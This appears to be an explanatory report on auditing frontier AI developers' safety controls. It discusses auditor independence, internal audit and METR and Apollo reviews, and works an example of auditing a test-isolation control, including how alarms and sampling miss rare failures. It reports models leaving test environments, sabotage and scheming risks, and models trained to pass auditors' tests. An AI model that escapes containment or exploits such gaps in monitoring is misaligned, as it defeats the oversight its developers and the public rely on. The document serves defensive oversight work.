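An auditor who examines all this will see valuable secrets. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an insider at Amazon's cloud business who noticed a security fault during a compliance review and later exploited it to reach customer data at the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce this risk by having auditors work on the premises, on monitored devices, and by giving the most sensitive material to only part of the team. Brundage and colleagues also want to prevent a developer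 from watching the auditor's tests and training its model to pass them. They think the auditor should count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Brundage and colleagues compare the system card published with a new model to a company's accounts. The safeguards behind the card correspond to the company's internal controls. Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine confidential records under professional rules and publish conclusions that strangers rely on.

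It also gives reasons for caution. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the auditor stood to lose a lot of money by displeasing its client. Audits also have a weak record of finding deliberate fraud, although the public tends to assume that they rule it out. The authors conclude that an AI auditor must either exclude some kinds of deception from the audit's scope or get unusually deep access. Their assurance levels may be most useful for making that choice visible, since a reader of an AAL-1 report would know that the auditor had not tried to detect deliberate deception.

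To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards for auditors, accredit them, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A government would give final approval to its standards, and people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the board seats. The body could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether they reached the same conclusion. The paper recommends that companies, insurers and philanthropists fund public reviews of audit quality until lawmakers create such a body.

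Inspection would not solve everything, as the PCAOB's own findings show, and the client would still be paying the auditor. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor would still hope to be hired again the next year. Insurers, large customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate reports because they pay for accidents. But they will care most about the risks they have insured, and the proposal expresses doubt that insurance suits the most uncertain risks of developing new models. The proposal does not choose between these options, though it calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. It would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for an AAL-3 audit.

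The small number of developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Other professions worry when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only the six signatories of the accord, for equal fees, would receive about 17 per cent of its fees from each. It would need other clients, or the limit would have to be higher. Many AI experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit but let other specialists on the team hold them if they disclose it.

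### Turning a framework into controls

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a developer follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which judge whether following it would reduce the risk enough. Their proposal concerns compliance reviews. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already promised to have outsiders review their compliance.

A reviewer could grade each promise as written, but vague promises produce vague grades. It is more useful to translate the framework into controls first. As an example, they take the objective that a model's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe, should remain accurate after release. They list five controls:

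- Two named employees monitor the safety case.
- The engineer on call has a procedure for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting users' feedback.
- Staff review the possible threats every quarter.
- Staff meet to check the safety case after each release.

The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls for each objective and marks each one "yes" or "no". Staff can follow a list of specific controls more easily than a general promise, and the reviewer can point to the control that failed. But a company could get five "yes" marks and still have an inaccurate safety case if the two monitors are monitors in name only and never read the document.

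Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms, as potential reviewers, highly for compliance experience but poorly for knowledge of frontier AI. They give firms that evaluate AI models the opposite ratings, so they suggest combining the two. In the most modest version of their proposal, an accounting firm grades the framework as written, the company announces that a review took place, and no finding delays anything. The more demanding versions delay certain development or release decisions until the company complies in key areas.

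### Auditors inside the company

A developer can also employ an internal audit team, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers who run them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that developers' checks extended beyond particular models and security systems to company-wide risk management. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance, and an internal audit team would fit the second layer of the White House accord.

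Gomez and colleagues sort audits by what the team examines. Audits of a model's behaviour give the most direct evidence of danger but become outdated quickly, as people find new ways around its safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and alarms, last longer. Audits of governance, such as who can stop a release, are the cheapest and last longest, but they can miss technical faults. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written procedures for handling security risks but left a known flaw open, and attackers used it.

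According to Gomez and colleagues, major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would fall behind by about three releases. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to half the time between releases. They recommend yearly audits for governance, more frequent ones for the riskiest areas, and automated checks where possible. Too many audits would also take time from safety work, because the staff who answer the auditors' questions are often the people doing that work.

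An in-house team knows the company and can review confidential information without sending it outside, but outsiders may not believe what the team reports. Gomez and colleagues prefer a permanent head of internal audit who brings in external specialists for particular jobs. That arrangement would not replace the independent auditor, but internal auditors can find faults that an outsider misses, as they did at WorldCom.

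### Outside reviews so far

The published reviews mostly concern particular models, and the reviewers saw only part of the evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic supplied test results, descriptions of safeguards, interviews and answers to a checklist. METR noted where the evidence was strong or limited, but relied mainly on Anthropic's answers. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

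METR also reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether someone could make its openly available model, gpt-oss, dangerous by retraining it. METR made recommendations without having the model's weights or running tests itself. Gomez and colleagues present this as proof that auditors can judge a method from documents alone. Auditors can judge a method's design this way, but documents cannot show whether staff carried it out properly. For a review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI gave METR private information about its plans, which let METR consider the risks of later models in advance.

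Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, received limited access to the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to look for signs of scheming. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's models. These arrangements let outsiders see more than a customer would, but only for a short time and on the developer's terms.

Brundage and colleagues report that tests by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that the developers then addressed before release. This changed the products, though not necessarily the way the companies work. The outside reviews of gpt-oss affected a method more directly. OpenAI reports in the model card that it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, and it describes both those it adopted and those it did not.

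Companies also rarely gave evaluators more than a few weeks, sometimes changed a model during testing, and often limited how many questions the evaluators could send. Brundage and colleagues knew of no established outside reviews of developers' safety culture or internal processes.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could watch decisions as they happen, which is closer to AAL-3 than any of these reviews. The arrangement will be much less useful if the company can choose which meetings the evaluators attend, or end their contract after a critical report.

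### One safety control, tested

The 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta differ, but in each one the model left a test that the developer meant it to stay inside.

A developer's framework could contain the sentence "We run risky tests in isolated environments." The sentence doesn't specify which tests are risky, what the environments are isolated from, or who checks. A developer whose isolation failed once in every 200 tests might still consider that a fair description.

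Suppose a developer runs 20,000 such tests a year and hires an auditor to examine this safeguard. They first need a criterion. In this example, a test is risky if the developer has switched off the model's safeguards or asked the model to find weaknesses in computer systems. During a risky test, the model may contact only systems on a pre-approved list, and if it contacts any other, the test must stop within one minute. Ideally an outside body would have written this criterion, but for now the auditor and the developer would probably have to agree on it themselves.

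The auditor then checks the design by following one test from the first request to the final report. Engineers may open an outside connection when a test needs one, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to close it afterwards, so it stays open for the next test in the same environment. The design is faulty because a model could get out even if every engineer followed the procedure.

To see how often test environments have unapproved connections, the auditor picks 25 tests at random and compares each environment's settings with the approved list. All 25 match. The developer's software saves the settings of every test, so the auditor then writes a short program to compare all 20,000 with the list. It finds an unapproved connection in 100 of them, or 0.5 per cent. In two of those 100 tests, the model had contacted an outside website but had done no damage.

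Managers reply that an alarm would have caught anything serious. The auditor stages 60 harmless attempts to contact an unapproved system. The alarm sounds every time, but staff take an average of 40 minutes to stop each one. The alarm had also sounded for the two real contacts, and staff had dismissed both as errors.

The auditor grades the fault by what it could lead to, as an accountant does when deciding whether there is a material weakness. An unapproved connection is open about twice a week, and a model could do a lot in 40 minutes. The auditor finds a reasonable possibility that a model will enter someone else's system before anyone stops it, and so reports that the control is ineffective, even though 99.5 per cent of tests met the first part of the criterion.

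The developer may dispute this or ask the auditor to leave out the team responsible for most of the open connections. Desai considers such moments the real test of an assessor's independence.

If the developer accepts the finding, it suspends risky tests while it makes repairs. New software closes all connections after each test and blocks the next one unless the settings match the list. The alarm now stops the test automatically. Three months later the auditor checks 5,000 new tests, finds no unapproved connection, and stages another 60 attempts, all of which end within a minute. The developer has changed how it tests models, even if the sentence in its framework is the same.

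An AAL-1 auditor who read the procedure carefully might have found the design fault, but could not have measured how often it mattered. An AAL-2 auditor with a sample of the logs could easily have drawn 25 tests that all passed. The auditor needed the complete records, which are expected only at AAL-3 under the proposal, although a developer could provide them for a single control much sooner.

### Why a small sample misses rare failures

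The clean sample of 25 was not bad luck. If a control fails in 0.5 per cent of runs, the chance that a sample of 25 contains at least one failure is:

1 − 0.995^25 ≈ 0.12, or 12 per cent

With 600 runs, it is:

1 − 0.995^600 ≈ 0.95, or 95 per cent

| Share of runs in which the control fails | Chance that 25 runs reveal it | Chance that 600 runs reveal it | Runs needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
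| 10 per cent | 93 per cent | Almost 100 per cent | 29 |
| 0.5 per cent | 12 per cent | 95 per cent | About 600 |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.25 per cent | 6 per cent | About 30,000 |

Financial auditors can often accept small samples because many small errors have to add up before investors are harmed. If the pump maker had wrongly paid 0.5 per cent of its $65 million of purchases, the error would have been $325,000, far below its $2 million materiality threshold. But a model that breaks into a hospital's computers even once does serious harm, and the sample sizes accountants use are not designed for an AI auditor checking for that kind of loss.

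Even a complete check of past runs may not be enough when failures are very rare. A control that fails in 0.01 per cent of runs would fail about twice a year at the invented developer. The auditor would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, more than the developer carries out in a year. A year without a failure would therefore be weak evidence that the control is good enough.

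Staging failures partly solves this problem. Real break-outs are rare, but the auditor can stage as many attempts as needed to test the alarm. If the alarm missed 5 per cent of attempts, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 60 staged attempts (0.95^60). Sixty successes are fairly good evidence that it catches more than 95 per cent of attempts like those staged. They are much weaker evidence that it would catch kinds of attempt the auditor did not think of.

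A second barrier also helps. If two barriers each fail independently in 0.5 per cent of runs, both will fail in 0.0025 per cent, or about once every two years at 20,000 runs a year. But the same mistake can open both, since an engineer who enters the wrong settings for one may enter them for the other, so the auditor has to look for shared causes before multiplying the two rates.

Continuous monitoring, in which software checks every run, removes the sampling problem for anything the software records. It would have found the 100 open connections on the days they occurred, not months later. It does not prevent the first failure, and someone must also audit the monitor, a problem Gomez and colleagues call a potential "infinite regress". In practice the regress can stop at a person who regularly stages failures and checks that the monitor reports them.

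The arithmetic also holds only if future runs resemble past ones. A purchasing clerk doesn't search for gaps in the invoice system, but a capable model given a difficult task may try every route available. The 5,000 clean tests after the repair are therefore weak evidence about a much more capable model. Before the developer tests one, it should have specialists try to break out of the environment, much as companies hire people to attack their own networks.

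### Objections to auditing safety controls

Critics can fairly object that there is no agreed definition of "safe enough". Brundage and colleagues admit that no sufficiently detailed criteria exist. Auditors of online platforms faced a similar gap and mostly adopted the platforms' own definitions. But the objection is stronger for some controls than for others. An auditor can decide whether a model contacted an unapproved system without settling how much risk society should accept. Nobody can yet decide as clearly whether a developer's remaining biological risk is acceptable. Auditors could start with containment, security and incident reporting, and state that they are not judging whether the model should be released.

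Another worry is that threats can change faster than audits. Between August and November 2025, Anthropic went from reporting that humans still directed the cyberattacks involving its model to disclosing a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. Any audit finished in the summer would have described a different threat. Brundage and colleagues answer that an audit opinion should name the model version and safeguards it covers and lapse when they change. Auditors would check slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review big decisions when they happen, and monitor settings constantly. This is good in principle, but nobody has agreed how large a change should cancel an opinion. If the threshold is too low, the company will be under permanent review, and if it is too high, opinions will remain in force after the systems they describe have changed significantly.

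Audits can also keep weak methods in use. A company that knows which test the auditor will repeat has a reason to keep that test and improve its score. This is the hardest objection to dismiss because, under section 404, hours grew and people complained about controls built for the auditor's benefit. Brundage and colleagues propose goals that last and methods that can change. For example, "no contact with unapproved systems" can remain the goal for years while the software that enforces it changes every month. They also want auditors to choose their own tests, but a company could then look for an auditor with easy tests, so someone would have to inspect the auditors.

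Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent or government safety evaluations of frontier models. At an assumed $250,000 per person per year, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would pay for four person-years of work. Auditing ten developers a year would take 40 people, more than a tenth of a workforce of 300, on top of their existing work. If an AAL-3 audit cost $4 million a year, auditing all ten would take 160 people, or over half. Yearly AAL-2 audits therefore look difficult but possible, while AAL-3 audits of all ten do not look feasible. Small auditors may also refuse the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits, so Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

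They also propose accrediting auditors and training academics to do some of the work. Dividing the work by the expertise it requires might help sooner. A cybersecurity auditor could compare 20,000 settings with an approved list today, because that requires no knowledge of how a model learns. Specialists, who are scarce, are needed to try to break out of the environment or to judge whether a test brings out everything a model can do.
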